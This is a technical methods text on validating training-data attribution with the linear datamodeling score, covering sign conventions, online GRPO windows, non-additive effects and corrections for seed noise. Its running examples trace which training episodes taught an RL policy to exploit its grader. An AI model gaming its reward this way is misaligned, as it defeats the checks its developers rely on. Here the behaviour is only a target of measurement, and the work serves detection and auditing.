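The original definition treats training as deterministic to keep the notation simple. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, include the seeds explicitly:

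1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train on each subset *R* times with different seeds and average the target over those runs.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Rank the subsets by average target and by summed score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings (the Spearman correlation).

The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Only the order matters, so the attribution scores need not be in the target's units. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets with between 5 and 100 seeds for each, or up to 10,000 training runs. Vary and colleagues define the LDS with the expected target over all seeds. An average over *R* runs only approximates that expectation, and the remaining noise lowers the LDS even when the attribution scores are perfect.

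### A worked example

Suppose a GRPO run contained six episodes with these attribution scores, in percentage points of the final policy's exploit rate: A +3, B +2, C +1, D 0, E −1 and F −2. A positive score means that the episode raised the rate. The experimenter deletes five different groups of three episodes and retrains after each deletion:

| Deleted episodes | Sum over deleted | Sum over retained | Exploit rate after retraining | Rank by retained sum | Rank by exploit rate |
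|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +6 | −3 | 26% | 1 | 2 |
| A, D, E | +2 | +1 | 24% | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, F | +1 | +2 | 31% | 3 | 4 |
| C, D, E | 0 | +3 | 29% | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | −3 | +6 | 33% | 5 | 5 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*M*(*M*² − 1))

The rank differences are −1, 1, −1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 4, and the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five groups are far too few for a real test, because a random ordering would score 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

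The six scores add up to +3, so each retained sum is 3 minus the deleted sum. Ranking by the deleted sums therefore reverses the order and gives −0.8. An experimenter who sums over deleted episodes must flip the sign, unless the scores already predict leave-one-out effects, which have the opposite sign.

The sign is easy to get wrong. Park and colleagues describe their formula for influence functions as the effect of giving an example more weight, while Bae and colleagues describe the same formula as the effect of removing the example. The formula has the sign of a removal. Bae and colleagues then define the LDS with sums over retained examples, so following both of their definitions literally would give an accurate method a negative score. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), whose test retains half of the training data in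 each subset, states that its scores follow a removal convention. The experimenter should fix the sign before looking at the results, because choosing whichever sign makes the correlation positive would turn a useless method's −0.1 into +0.1.

### Adapting the test to online training

An online run collects its data during training, whereas in supervised learning the training set exists beforehand and subsets can be drawn from it. The experimenter therefore chooses a window of one or more rounds in the baseline run, saves a checkpoint at the start of the window and scores the items collected within it. The experimenter then draws the groups from these items and starts every deletion run from the checkpoint.

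A window of several rounds causes a problem if the changed policy collects its own data. Suppose a group contains episodes from rounds 10 and 11. Once the deletion run has dropped the round-10 episodes, its policy may never generate the round-11 episodes that the experimenter planned to delete. There are a few ways around this:

- Draw all groups from the first round and let the policy generate everything afterwards. This measures the recollection effect of one round's data.
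- Replay the recorded episodes throughout the window, delete items from any of its rounds, and let the policy generate new episodes only after the window ends.
- Delete by position, such as the third episode of round 11, whatever it turns out to be. The attribution scores then describe different episodes from the ones the run deletes.

The first option is best for causal claims because the scores and the deletions concern the same episodes and the later data can change in response.

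The supervised LDS is usually an average over many test examples, up to 2,000 in the experiments of Bae and colleagues. A reinforcement-learning test often has a single target, such as the exploit rate, so it gives only one correlation. If the attribution scores are worthless, that correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(*M* − 1), or about 0.1 for 100 groups. Halving the standard deviation takes about 400 groups.

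#### Choosing the groups

Random groups differ in their summed scores only because some happen to contain more of the influential items. If α is the fraction of the pool in each group, the standard deviation of these sums is proportional to √(α(1 − α)), which is largest when each group is half the pool. But removing half of a batch changes the policy a lot, and gradient-based scores estimate the effects of small changes. Deleting a tenth of the pool still gives 60% of the maximum spread. All groups should be the same size, so that the general effect of training on less data is similar for each and does not affect the ranking.

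The experimenter must also choose whether to draw individual records, whole episodes or whole prompt groups. A random group of records contains a few steps from nearly every episode, so the groups tend to be similar. If an episode has 100 records and each has the same effect, the effects of deleting groups of whole episodes vary ten times as much as those of deleting equally large groups of scattered records. Effects within a real episode partly cancel, so the increase in variation is usually smaller. Testing record-level scores still requires deleting individual records.

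In GRPO, deleting all the responses to a prompt leaves no siblings whose advantages might need to be recalculated. However, it can't test how the scores rank responses within a group, which matters when an engineer wants to know which response the policy learned an exploit from.

Nautiyal points out that in GRPO, the size of a step's gradient partly depends on how many of its prompt groups had mixed rewards. In the planted-behaviour runs, ranking training steps by gradient size alone found the boosted episodes nearly as well as the attribution methods did, and sometimes better. An LDS test should therefore include gradient size as a baseline alongside random scores.

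Deleting random groups may also leave the target unchanged, as Nautiyal's random deletions did. If every deletion leaves a coarse target at the same value, all the groups tie and the LDS is undefined. The experimenter can use more test prompts or choose groups with different numbers of suspicious episodes. Choosing groups this way produces a clearer signal, but the score then describes those groups rather than random ones.

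### Results on Ant and HalfCheetah

Liu and colleagues ran an LDS test on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They trained each for two consecutive rounds with KL-regularised PPO, which penalises moving away from the old policy. They drew 100 random groups of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times without each group. The runs were independent, and the changed policy generated new episodes for the later data. For each group, they averaged the change in a validation loss over the 32 runs and compared it with the group's summed scores. They repeated this with three seeds, for 9,600 retraining runs per robot.

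| Attribution score | LDS on Ant | LDS on HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Error estimates from three seeds are very uncertain, so it helps to compare the results with chance. If the scores had no predictive value, the average of three correlations, each over 100 groups, would have a standard deviation of about 0.058. RL-IF's results are 3.3 and 3.8 standard deviations above zero, so they almost certainly reflect a real signal. TracIn's result on Ant is no better than chance.

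RL-IF is probably better than TracIn, but three seeds are too few to tell by how much. Liu and colleagues write that RL-IF substantially outperforms TracIn, but the gaps of 0.14 on Ant and 0.08 on HalfCheetah are only 1.3 and 1.8 standard errors if the errors are independent. RL-IF did score higher on both robots, and its ordinary (Pearson) correlations were also higher, at 0.18 on Ant and 0.27 on HalfCheetah, against 0.03 and 0.17 for TracIn.

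#### What a score of 0.2 means

An LDS of 0.2 is low in practical terms. If the summed scores and measured effects are roughly normally distributed, then for two groups picked at random, the scores will correctly predict about 57% of the time which deletion leads to the higher loss, compared with 50% for random guessing.

This could be because the scores are inaccurate, because noise remains in the averages of 32 runs, or because the effects of records are not additive. The LDS alone cannot separate these causes. Its size also depends on the set-up. In a test with an image classifier, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that every method did better when the pool of scored examples was smaller. A higher LDS for a supervised method on another task therefore does not show that RL-IF is a poor method.

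The amount of data each deletion removed also matters, but Liu and colleagues do not say which pool the 4,096 records came from. With the settings they list for these robots, one round produces only 8 × 512 = 4,096 records, so a group of that size would be the entire round. But their formal unit is one use of a record in one minibatch. With 20 passes over the data, a round has 81,920 uses, so each group may have been 5% of them, and a typical record would have lost one of its 20 uses. Such a small change would make it reasonable to assume that effects add up, but would leave little signal. If the pool was instead the 8,192 records of both rounds, each group was half the data, which is hard to reconcile with generating new episodes in the second round.

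#### Why the sampling term made no difference

Including RL-IF's sampling term left the LDS almost unchanged, even though the retraining runs collected new data. One reason may be that the window was only two rounds long, so a deletion in the first round could influence data collection only once.

To quantify their explanation, Liu and colleagues multiply the learning rate by a measure of how strongly action probabilities respond to the weights, then divide by the curvature of the training loss. The result was 0.0092 in FrozenLake, where the sampling term seemed to help in the single-deletion test, but 0.000018 in HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 in Ant. Most of the difference between FrozenLake and Ant comes from the curvature, which was about 1,800 times greater in Ant. This ratio is only a rough guide. The paper also proves an upper limit on the relative size of the sampling effect, and that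 limit does not fall as the curvature rises.

The equal scores show that the sampling term was too small to change the order of the groups much. The deletions may still have changed data collection, because the term could be a poor estimate of that effect. To find out, one could retrain without the same 100 groups while replaying the recorded second round. The difference between the two measured effects would be the part due to new data.

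### Whether effects add up

Summing scores makes sense only if the effect of deleting a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects, an assumption Liu and colleagues state. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that retraining itself is not additive in this way. The sums come from a first-order approximation, which treats the target as a linear function of small changes in the training weights.

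Online reinforcement learning violates the assumption in several ways. The simplest is redundancy, which is why Pruthi and colleagues object to single deletions. Suppose a policy can learn the same exploit from either of two episodes, and training on at least one of them gives the final policy an exploit rate of 20%. Deleting one episode doesn't change the rate, but deleting both lowers it by 20 points.

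Normalising advantages has a similar effect. Take a GRPO group in which responses A and B earn a reward of 1 while C and D earn 0. C's advantage is −1. If the program recalculates advantages after a deletion, removing either A or B changes C's advantage to −0.71, an increase of 0.29. Removing both makes all remaining rewards equal, so C's advantage becomes 0. That is an increase of 1, while the two separate increases add up to only 0.59. Keeping the original advantages avoids this, as does deleting whole prompt groups.

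The effects of deleting groups can also fail to add up because deletions change how the policy explores. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses exploit the grader and it writes 64 responses in the next round. The chance that at least one is an exploit is 96%. Deleting either of two groups of episodes lowers the exploit rate to 3% and this chance to 86%. Deleting both lowers the rate to 1% and the chance to 47%. Each deletion alone lowers the chance by about 10 percentage points, but together they lower it by 49. A policy update that seems unimportant while exploits are common could determine whether the policy ever finds another once they are rare.

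Heo and colleagues partly correct for such interactions by adding ½δᵀ*H*δ to the usual sum, where δ is the total shift in the weights from deleting a group and *H* describes the curvature of the target. Because δ is a sum over the deleted examples, this adds a term for every pair of them. On six combinations of dataset and supervised model, the corrected predictions tracked the effects of deleting groups better than plain sums did. The correction does not account for changes in the data a policy collects.

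#### What additive scores cannot distinguish

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which perfectly accurate scores have no LDS. Adapted to episodes, the example involves an exploit that takes two steps. Episodes 1 and 2 each teach the first step, and episodes 3 and 4 each teach the second. The policy learns the exploit if training includes at least one episode from each pair.

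The Shapley value of an episode is its average contribution over all the orders in which the episodes could be added to the training set. By symmetry, each of the four episodes has a value of 1/4, so the summed score for any two retained episodes is 1/2. But training on four of the six possible pairs produces the exploit, and training on the other two does not. Because the predictions are all tied, their correlation with the results is undefined. The same four scores would also be correct if each episode raised the chance of learning the exploit by a quarter, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which situation applies.

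This limitation applies to any method that assigns each item one fixed number. Heidari and colleagues prove that predictions from such scores give an item the same effect no matter which other items are present. Their method instead learns a function from whole subsets to training outcomes. It represents that function as a network of small tables of numbers (tensors), which can describe interactions among many items without a separate number for every combination.

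They measured how much summing scores reduces accuracy on a reasoning task that required combining several arithmetic steps, with eight groups of training data. A flexible kernel datamodel had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results when it predicted each subset directly. When they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added those values, the correlation fell to 0.386. For their own tensor model, it fell from 0.697 to 0.358. A linear datamodel, which doesn't model interactions, had a correlation of 0.341 either way.

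That task was designed to contain strong interactions, so it exaggerates the usual problem. When Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on subsets of facts about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results for new subsets, and a single tensor model explained 67%.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) compared linear and kernel models of how training tasks affect one another. On CIFAR-10, the linear model's error was 4.4 and the kernel model's was 1.0. In reinforcement learning with several objectives, the two errors were close (0.2 ± 0.1 and 0.1 ± 0.1), which suggests that effects there were nearly additive. However, that experiment included or excluded whole tasks, which are less likely than episodes to be near copies of one another.

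#### Testing the assumption directly

An experimenter can check whether two groups, A and B, interact by training four versions for each seed: the baseline, one without A, one without B and one without either. The interaction is the effect of deleting both groups minus the sum of their separate effects. If every pair of runs with the same seed has correlation ρ, the variance of the interaction measured from one seed is 4σ²(1 − ρ), twice that of a single paired difference. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many seeds as detecting an equally large effect of deleting one group.

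This check is worth running on groups that are likely to interact, such as two sets of similar exploits. Testing random groups would mostly measure the average interaction, which could be small even if the important episodes depend heavily on one another.

### Why a good group score does not validate single scores

If effects were exactly additive and noiseless, the LDS would be very informative about single episodes. The Pearson correlation between summed scores and group effects, taken over all groups of a given size, would equal the correlation between individual scores and individual effects. Grouping would only make the effects easier to measure.

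Even then, a high LDS would leave important errors undetected. Adding 10 to every attribution score raises the sums of all equally large groups by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Scores of +9, +10 and +11 would therefore get the same LDS as the true effects of −1, 0 and +1, even though the harmful episode now has a positive score. An LDS computed on groups of one size cannot show whether the scores correctly separate helpful episodes from harmful ones.

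A few influential episodes can also dominate the result. Suppose ten episodes out of 1,000 have an effect of 1, and half of the rest have an effect of +0.02 and half −0.02. A method that scores the ten correctly and gives all the others zero would reach a Pearson correlation of 0.98, even though it couldn't rank the other 990.

When effects are not additive, the scores that best predict the effect of deleting groups can be wrong for single deletions. In the example of two redundant episodes, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But if the experimenter deletes half the data at random, the other episode is missing half the time, and in those cases deleting the first lowers the exploit rate by 20 points, so its average contribution is 10 points. Scores of 10 for each episode give the best additive prediction for random halves, while the correct leave-one-out scores of zero predict no change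 even when both episodes are deleted.

Heidari and colleagues describe this dependence with a curve that gives an item's average contribution when each of the other items is present with probability *t*. For the redundant episodes, the contribution is 20(1 − *t*), which is 10 points when half the data remain, 2 points when 90% remain, and zero when nothing else is missing. Deleting smaller groups therefore brings the test closer to the leave-one-out effect. Zhang and colleagues prove that the scores from linear datamodels fitted to random subsets approach influence functions when interactions are weak, but otherwise depend on the fraction of data retained. In a classification task with nearly additive effects, both kinds of score correlated with leave-one-out retraining at about 0.97 or higher.

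Tests on ordinary neural networks often give quite different results. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution methods on models that classify handwritten digits. For a linear classifier, all the methods beat random scores on both leave-one-out effects and LDS. For a small neural network, none predicted leave-one-out effects well, though several had a positive LDS. TRAK with scores averaged over 50 models did best. Seed noise could have hidden leave-one-out effects that the methods predicted correctly, because Deng and colleagues trained only one model for each of the 5,000 deleted examples.

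An experimenter can narrow the gap between the two kinds of test by repeating the LDS test with smaller groups, such as 100 episodes, then 30, then 10. Seed noise will lower the correlation as the groups shrink. If the correlation falls further than this noise would cause, the scores probably identify useful types of data without ranking the individual episodes correctly. Showing that one episode taught the policy an exploit still requires deleting that episode.

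## Correcting the score for seed noise

An experimenter can calculate how much seed noise lowers an LDS. Adding more subsets makes the estimate of the lowered correlation more precise but does not remove the effect.

### How noise lowers the score

Vary and colleagues split the target from each retraining run into a signal and noise. The signal is the average target over all possible seeds for the subset of data used in that run, and the noise is the difference between the run's target and that average. Let *v* be the variance of the signal between subsets. The noise ratio λ is the noise variance divided by *v*.

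Averaging over *R* independent seeds divides the noise variance by *R*. The averaged results therefore vary between subsets with variance

*v* + λ*v*/*R* = *v*(1 + λ/*R*)

The noise averages to zero for every subset, so it does not change the covariance between the results and the summed attribution scores. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the noise has raised one of these by a factor of √(1 + λ/*R*). It follows that

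observed score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/*R*)

This formula does not include the number of subsets, *M*. Charles Spearman described the same effect of measurement error in 1904.

With the ratios that Vary and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 and two language tasks, deciding whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and predicting Wikipedia text (WikiText-2), the formula gives the highest Pearson score that any attribution method could expect:

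| Task and model | λ | One seed | Five seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The image classifier started from random weights, while the two language models started from pre-trained ones, which probably explains some of the difference.

These values apply only to the set-ups that produced them. In all three experiments, each subset was a random half of the data. If effects are additive, the signal variance is proportional to α(1 − α), as is the variance of the summed scores. Deleting 5% of the data instead of half would then raise λ from 3.43 to about 18.

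An experimenter can use the same rule to calculate how much noise alone should lower the LDS as the groups get smaller. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 episodes, λ is 1 for groups of 100, and the experimenter uses five seeds. A noise-free score of 0.5 would then appear as 0.46 for groups of 100, 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.30 for groups of 10.

The noise also differs between training methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five kinds of post-training, some of which included GRPO, on three language models with three seeds each. Between seeds, a political agreement score had a typical standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training. That is a 40-fold range in variance, so an experimenter should measure λ instead of using a value from another paper.

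### Subtracting the noise

At least two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise, because two runs on the same subset differ only by noise. The correction has five steps:

1. For each subset, calculate the mean of its results and their sample variance between seeds (dividing by *R* − 1).
2. Average these variances over all subsets. This estimates the noise variance.
3. Calculate the variance of the subset means and subtract the noise variance divided by *R*. The remainder estimates the signal variance.
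4. Calculate the covariance between the subset means and the summed attribution scores.
5. Divide the covariance by the standard deviation of the summed scores and by the square root of the signal variance. If the result lies outside the range from −1 to 1, replace it with the nearer limit.

The six-episode example used to introduce the LDS can show the arithmetic. Suppose each of its five exploit rates was the average of two runs:

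| Deleted episodes | Summed score of retained episodes | First run | Second run | Mean | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −3 | 24% | 28% | 26% | 8 |
| A, D, E | +1 | 23% | 25% | 24% | 2 |
| B, C, F | +2 | 33% | 29% | 31% | 8 |
| C, D, E | +3 | 28% | 30% | 29% | 2 |
| D, E, F | +6 | 31% | 35% | 33% | 8 |

The average variance between seeds is 5.6, so noise contributes about 2.8 to the variance of the means, which is 13.3. That leaves 10.5 for the signal. The covariance between the means and the summed scores is 8.9, and the variance of the summed scores is 10.7. The ordinary Pearson correlation is 8.9/√(10.7 × 13.3) = 0.75, and the corrected one is 8.9/√(10.7 × 10.5) = 0.84.

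The correction increases the score and its standard error by about the same factor, so it cannot make a chance result significant. It also doesn't change the ranking of attribution methods tested on the same retraining results, because each method's score gets the same correction.

The correction works badly when noise makes up most of the variance, because the estimated signal variance is then a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. The estimate can even be negative, in which case the algorithm returns zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues never let the estimate fall below a quarter of the observed variance. This limits the correction to a factor of two, so some of the attenuation remains when λ/*R* is above 3.

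### More seeds or more subsets

An experimenter who can afford *N* = *M* × *R* retraining runs has to divide them between subsets and seeds. With plain averaging, extra seeds reduce the bias but leave fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues prove that the typical error is at most proportional to

√(*R*/*N*) + λ/*R*

With plain averaging, the best compromise is to increase *R* in proportion to *N*^(1/3), which makes the error shrink as *N*^(−1/3). With the correction, *R* can stay at two while all extra runs go to new subsets, and the error shrinks as *N*^(−1/2). Halving the error takes eight times as many runs with plain averaging and four times as many with the correction.

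Vary and colleagues tested this by estimating the score from some seeds and comparing it with a reference calculated from others. On CIFAR-10, the plain average levelled off below the reference, as the formula predicts. Correcting with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging with 20.

Most published scores contain some seed noise, and many use five seeds per subset. To compare a new result with a five-seed score, an experimenter can put the noise back by dividing the corrected score by √(1 + λ/5). Reconstructing the five-seed score from two seeds reduced the number of retraining runs by a factor of two to five compared with measuring it directly, at the same accuracy. If both approaches needed the same number of subsets, using two seeds instead of five would reduce the runs by a factor of 2.5.

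Since the LDS normally uses ranks, the corrected Pearson correlation *r* needs a conversion:

Spearman correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(*r*/2)

This formula is exact when the summed scores and the retraining results follow a joint normal distribution. The perfect predictor with a Pearson score of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 would have a Spearman score of about 0.46. Across 220 combinations of task, method and number of seeds, the Pearson and Spearman scores differed by up to about 0.02, and the normal approximation predicted the difference to within 0.006.

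### The bias from too few subsets

Even without seed noise, a Spearman correlation calculated from a few subsets is too close to zero on average. This is because the true score depends only on each subset's rank among all possible subsets, and a subset's rank among five others is a poor estimate of that.

The size of the bias depends on Kendall's τ, another rank correlation. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With *M* subsets, the expected Spearman correlation differs from the true one by

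3(τ − true Spearman correlation)/(*M* + 1)

For weak, roughly normal relationships, τ is about two thirds of the Spearman correlation. The measured LDS is then too low by a fraction of about 1/(*M* + 1), which is 20% for four subsets, 3% for 32 and 1% for 100. The following estimate removes the bias:

((*M* + 1) × measured Spearman correlation − 3 × measured τ)/(*M* − 2)

In the six-episode example, the LDS was 0.8. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of groups and disagree on two, so τ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1.0. The attribution scores may still be imperfect, because this estimate is right on average but, with only five groups, can be far off in any one test.

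Vary and colleagues used 300 CIFAR-10 subsets with 40 seeds each and checked how closely smaller samples reproduced the score from all 300. For the attribution method TRAK, the corrected estimate from four subsets had a typical error of 3.2%. With 32 subsets, the corrected estimate was as accurate as the ordinary LDS was with 96.

Those figures are averages over 2,000 test images, and averaging cancels most of the chance variation but none of the bias. In a reinforcement-learning test with one target and 32 groups, the single correlation varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.18, whereas the bias would lower a score of 0.2 by only about 0.006. The correction is still worth making because it requires no extra training, but an experimenter should not expect it to replace two thirds of the groups.

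### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores have random variation of their own, for example from the trained model used to calculate them or from random compression of the gradients. Averaging the scores from several models (an ensemble) reduces it. If *c* is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions, the LDS of an ensemble of *E* members can be forecast from *K* members:

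forecast = score with *K* members × √((1 + *c*/*K*)/(1 + *c*/*E*))

The experimenter estimates *c* from the differences between members' predictions, since subtracting them cancels the part they share. If *c* is 2 and two members give a score of 0.30, ten should give about 0.39, and adding more would never raise it above 0.42. In most of the experiments of Vary and colleagues, forecasts from two members were within 0.008 of the measured values. TRAK scores based on single models were noisier, so the CIFAR-10 forecast for them needed five members.

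When judging a method, it makes sense to remove noise in the retraining results, because that noise comes from the test. Noise in the attribution scores should stay in, because it affects any engineer who uses scores from one model. The forecast is useful for deciding whether a larger ensemble would be worth the compute.

Such an ensemble is also harder to build in online reinforcement learning, because a run with another seed produces different episodes. The members could differ only in steps that come after the episodes are collected, such as minibatch order or gradient compression.

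### Using the same seeds for every subset

The attenuation formula assumes that every subset has its own independent seeds. The experimenter can instead use the same *R* seeds for every subset. Each result then has three parts: the subset's signal, an offset that the seed adds equally to every subset's result, and a remainder that depends on both the subset and the seed.

Suppose one seed raises the exploit rate by four percentage points regardless of which data the experimenter deletes. This offset disturbs the order of the groups if seeds are independent, because it affects only some of them, but shared seeds move every group by the same amount, so the offset cancels in the correlation. Only the seed noise that differs between groups then lowers the score. If the noise in runs with the same seed has a correlation of 0.9 between subsets, sharing seeds reduces λ by a factor of ten. On CIFAR-10,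 this would lower λ from 3.43 to 0.34 and raise the one-seed ceiling from 0.48 to 0.86.

Sharing seeds also requires a different noise estimate. The ordinary variance between seeds includes the seed offsets, which no longer contribute to the variance between subsets, so subtracting it would remove too much. Suppose the signal variance is 4, the offset variance is 5, the remainder variance is 1, and there are two shared seeds. The variance of the subset means is then 4 + 1/2 = 4.5. The ordinary noise estimate is 5 + 1 = 6, and subtracting half of it leaves 1.5 instead of 4, which makes the corrected score 63% too high. If the offset variance were 9, the estimated signal variance would be negative.

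The remedy is to centre the results by seed before estimating the noise, by subtracting each seed's average over all subsets from that seed's results. Vary and colleagues did this for WikiText-2, following the shared-seed design in Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues' *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library for data attribution. The WikiText-2 value of λ, 0.39, therefore excludes the common offset, whereas the CIFAR-10 and QNLI values come from independent seeds and include all the noise.

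Shared seeds also violate the proofs' assumption that the results for different subsets are independent. The remainder may not be pure noise, because a seed can make certain training data more influential in all the runs that use it. Adding subsets does not average out this effect, and attribution scores calculated from a run with the same seed may predict it.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix all the randomness in training. They divide a method's prediction error into a reducible part and an irreducible part that comes from seeds, and fixing the randomness removes the second. The target is then the effect of deletions on one specific model, rather than their average effect across training runs. Their method, which differentiates exactly through every training update, reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 when they deleted random sets of 1% of the data, compared with 0.25 for the best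 earlier method. Quirke and colleagues measured 0.98 for the same method on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using 400 retraining runs.

Such a score is weak evidence about other seeds. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a 152-million-parameter language model learning arithmetic. Across four windows of 100 training steps, the method's median LDS was at least 0.99 in three windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. But its rankings of the same blocks of text in runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers had correlations of between −0.01 and 0.09. If scores from two runs correlate at 0.09, each set correlates with the average over many runs at only about √0.09, or 0.3. The patterns for whole categories of data, such as worked examples, did carry over between runs.

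To test whether attribution scores predict average effects, an experimenter should therefore retrain with several seeds, excluding the one that produced the scores.

### An illustration with the Ant robot

Liu and colleagues did not report λ for their LDS test, which used 32 seeds per group. As an illustration, this is what the Pearson score of 0.179 on Ant, for RL-IF without its sampling term, would become without noise for several assumed values of λ:

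| Assumed λ | Correction factor | Noise-free Pearson score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.43 (as on CIFAR-10) | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 218 | 2.79 | 0.50 |
| 967 | 5.59 | 1.00 |

Seed noise alone could explain the low score only if seeds contributed nearly a thousand times as much variance as the choice of group. This ratio, λ, seems unlikely to be that high for groups of 4,096 records, but nobody can rule it out without the individual results. Liu and colleagues could calculate λ from the runs they already have. Unless λ is in the hundreds, most of the shortfall must come from inaccurate scores or from effects that are not additive.

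The correction also suggests that the 3,200 runs Liu and colleagues used for each training seed would be better divided into more groups with fewer seeds each. When the score is low, an ordinary correlation has a standard error of about 1/√*M*, and the correction multiplies this by √(1 + λ/*R*). If λ is known accurately, the corrected score therefore has a standard error of about √((*R* + λ)/*N*). With λ at 3.43, this is 0.105 for 100 groups with 32 seeds each, but 0.041 for 1,600 groups with two seeds each.

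With λ at 32, two seeds per group would be too few because noise would make up 94% of the variance between group averages. The estimate of signal variance would be unreliable even with 1,600 groups. Eight seeds for each of 400 groups would be safer, with a standard error of about 0.11 compared with 0.14 for the original design.

### What could differ in reinforcement learning

Vary and colleagues tested these corrections only on supervised models. In reinforcement learning, the noise probably differs between groups. After most of the early exploits are deleted, the policy might discover the exploit on some seeds and not on others, while deleting unrelated episodes changes little. Unequal noise does not bias the Pearson correction, which depends only on the average noise variance. But a few unstable groups could dominate both the noise estimate and the correlation, so the experimenter should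 check each group's variance before averaging.

The results may also be far from normally distributed. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and another algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and measured the average return over each whole run. A statistical test found a significant departure from a normal distribution in about 68% of cases. Some of these distributions were lopsided and some had two peaks. The supervised models they trained for comparison varied much less.

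On one task, pendulum swing-up, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, with two seeds per group, both runs succeed or both fail in 58% of groups, where the estimated noise is close to zero, while in the other 42% it is very large. The average over groups is still correct in expectation, but it takes many more groups to stabilize than it would with normal noise. The conversion to a Spearman score is also doubtful, so it is safer to report the corrected Pearson score alongside the ordinary LDS.

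Language-model training can fail in the same way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on text-based household tasks, adding a loss for predicting the model's next observation. In one configuration, two of three seeds collapsed permanently, while the third gave the study's best result with that loss.

Discarding failed runs as outliers can hide the effect of a deletion. Suppose successful runs earn 800 points, failed runs earn nothing, and a deletion raises the failure rate from 30% to 50%. The average return falls from 560 to 400, but the average among successful runs stays at 800. The experimenter should keep every run that failed because of training, and can report the failure rate as a separate target. If a machine fault interrupted a run, the experimenter should repeat it with the same seed.

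An experimenter with many seeds per group can test the correction directly, as Vary and colleagues did. The experimenter estimates the noise-free score from two or more seeds, compares it with a reference calculated from the held-out seeds, and repeats this for many random splits. If the estimates are consistently above or below the reference, the correction is unsuitable for that training set-up.

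## Other tests of a score's predictions

An LDS test usually takes hundreds of retraining runs, even with the noise correction. Many attribution papers therefore use other tests, from a single gradient step to a full training run on filtered data. A method can pass some of these tests without predicting the effect of any particular episode.

### Deleting the top-ranked items

The experimenter deletes the items with the highest scores, retrains, and compares the result with that of deleting a random set of the same size. If the scores are right, deleting the top-scoring items should change the target more. These items have the largest predicted effects, so the signal is stronger than for random groups and a few seeds may be enough.

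Li and colleagues ran a large version of this test on GPT2-small, again with supervised learning. They used LoRIF and LoGRA to score all 232,585 blocks of training text for each of ten held-out passages. For each passage they removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring blocks and retrained with three seeds, which comes to 480 deletion runs. The target was perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the passage better. The table gives the average change from training on all the data:

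| Blocks removed | Top-ranked, LoRIF | Top-ranked, LoGRA | Bottom-ranked, LoRIF | Bottom-ranked, LoGRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | +0.90 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| 1% | +2.87 | +2.77 | −0.68 | −0.60 |
| 10% | +7.87 | +7.63 | −2.65 | −2.50 |
| 25% | +13.11 | +12.71 | −4.25 | −4.14 |

Removing 128 blocks shortens training by 48 of about 87,000 updates, so the shorter training cannot explain the rise of 0.87. When 25% of the blocks are removed, the lost updates probably do matter, as Li and colleagues point out, but they did not delete blocks at random to measure the effect. Their deletions of the bottom-ranked blocks are a partial substitute, because these shortened training by the same amount and perplexity still fell. The 17.4-point gap between LoRIF's two 25% deletions must therefore come mostly from which blocks were removed.

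The test gave much weaker evidence about which method is better. For top-ranked deletions, the difference between LoRIF and LoGRA was clearly above zero only at 25%, where it was 0.40 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.86).

This kind of test checks only the extremes of a ranking. A method that identified the top 1% correctly and put everything else in random order would pass a 1% deletion. The test also measures the combined effect of all the deleted items, so twenty influential items could account for the result of deleting 128. Redundancy can make correct scores look wrong, because if the experimenter deletes 100 of 200 similar exploit episodes, the agent may still learn the exploit from the rest.

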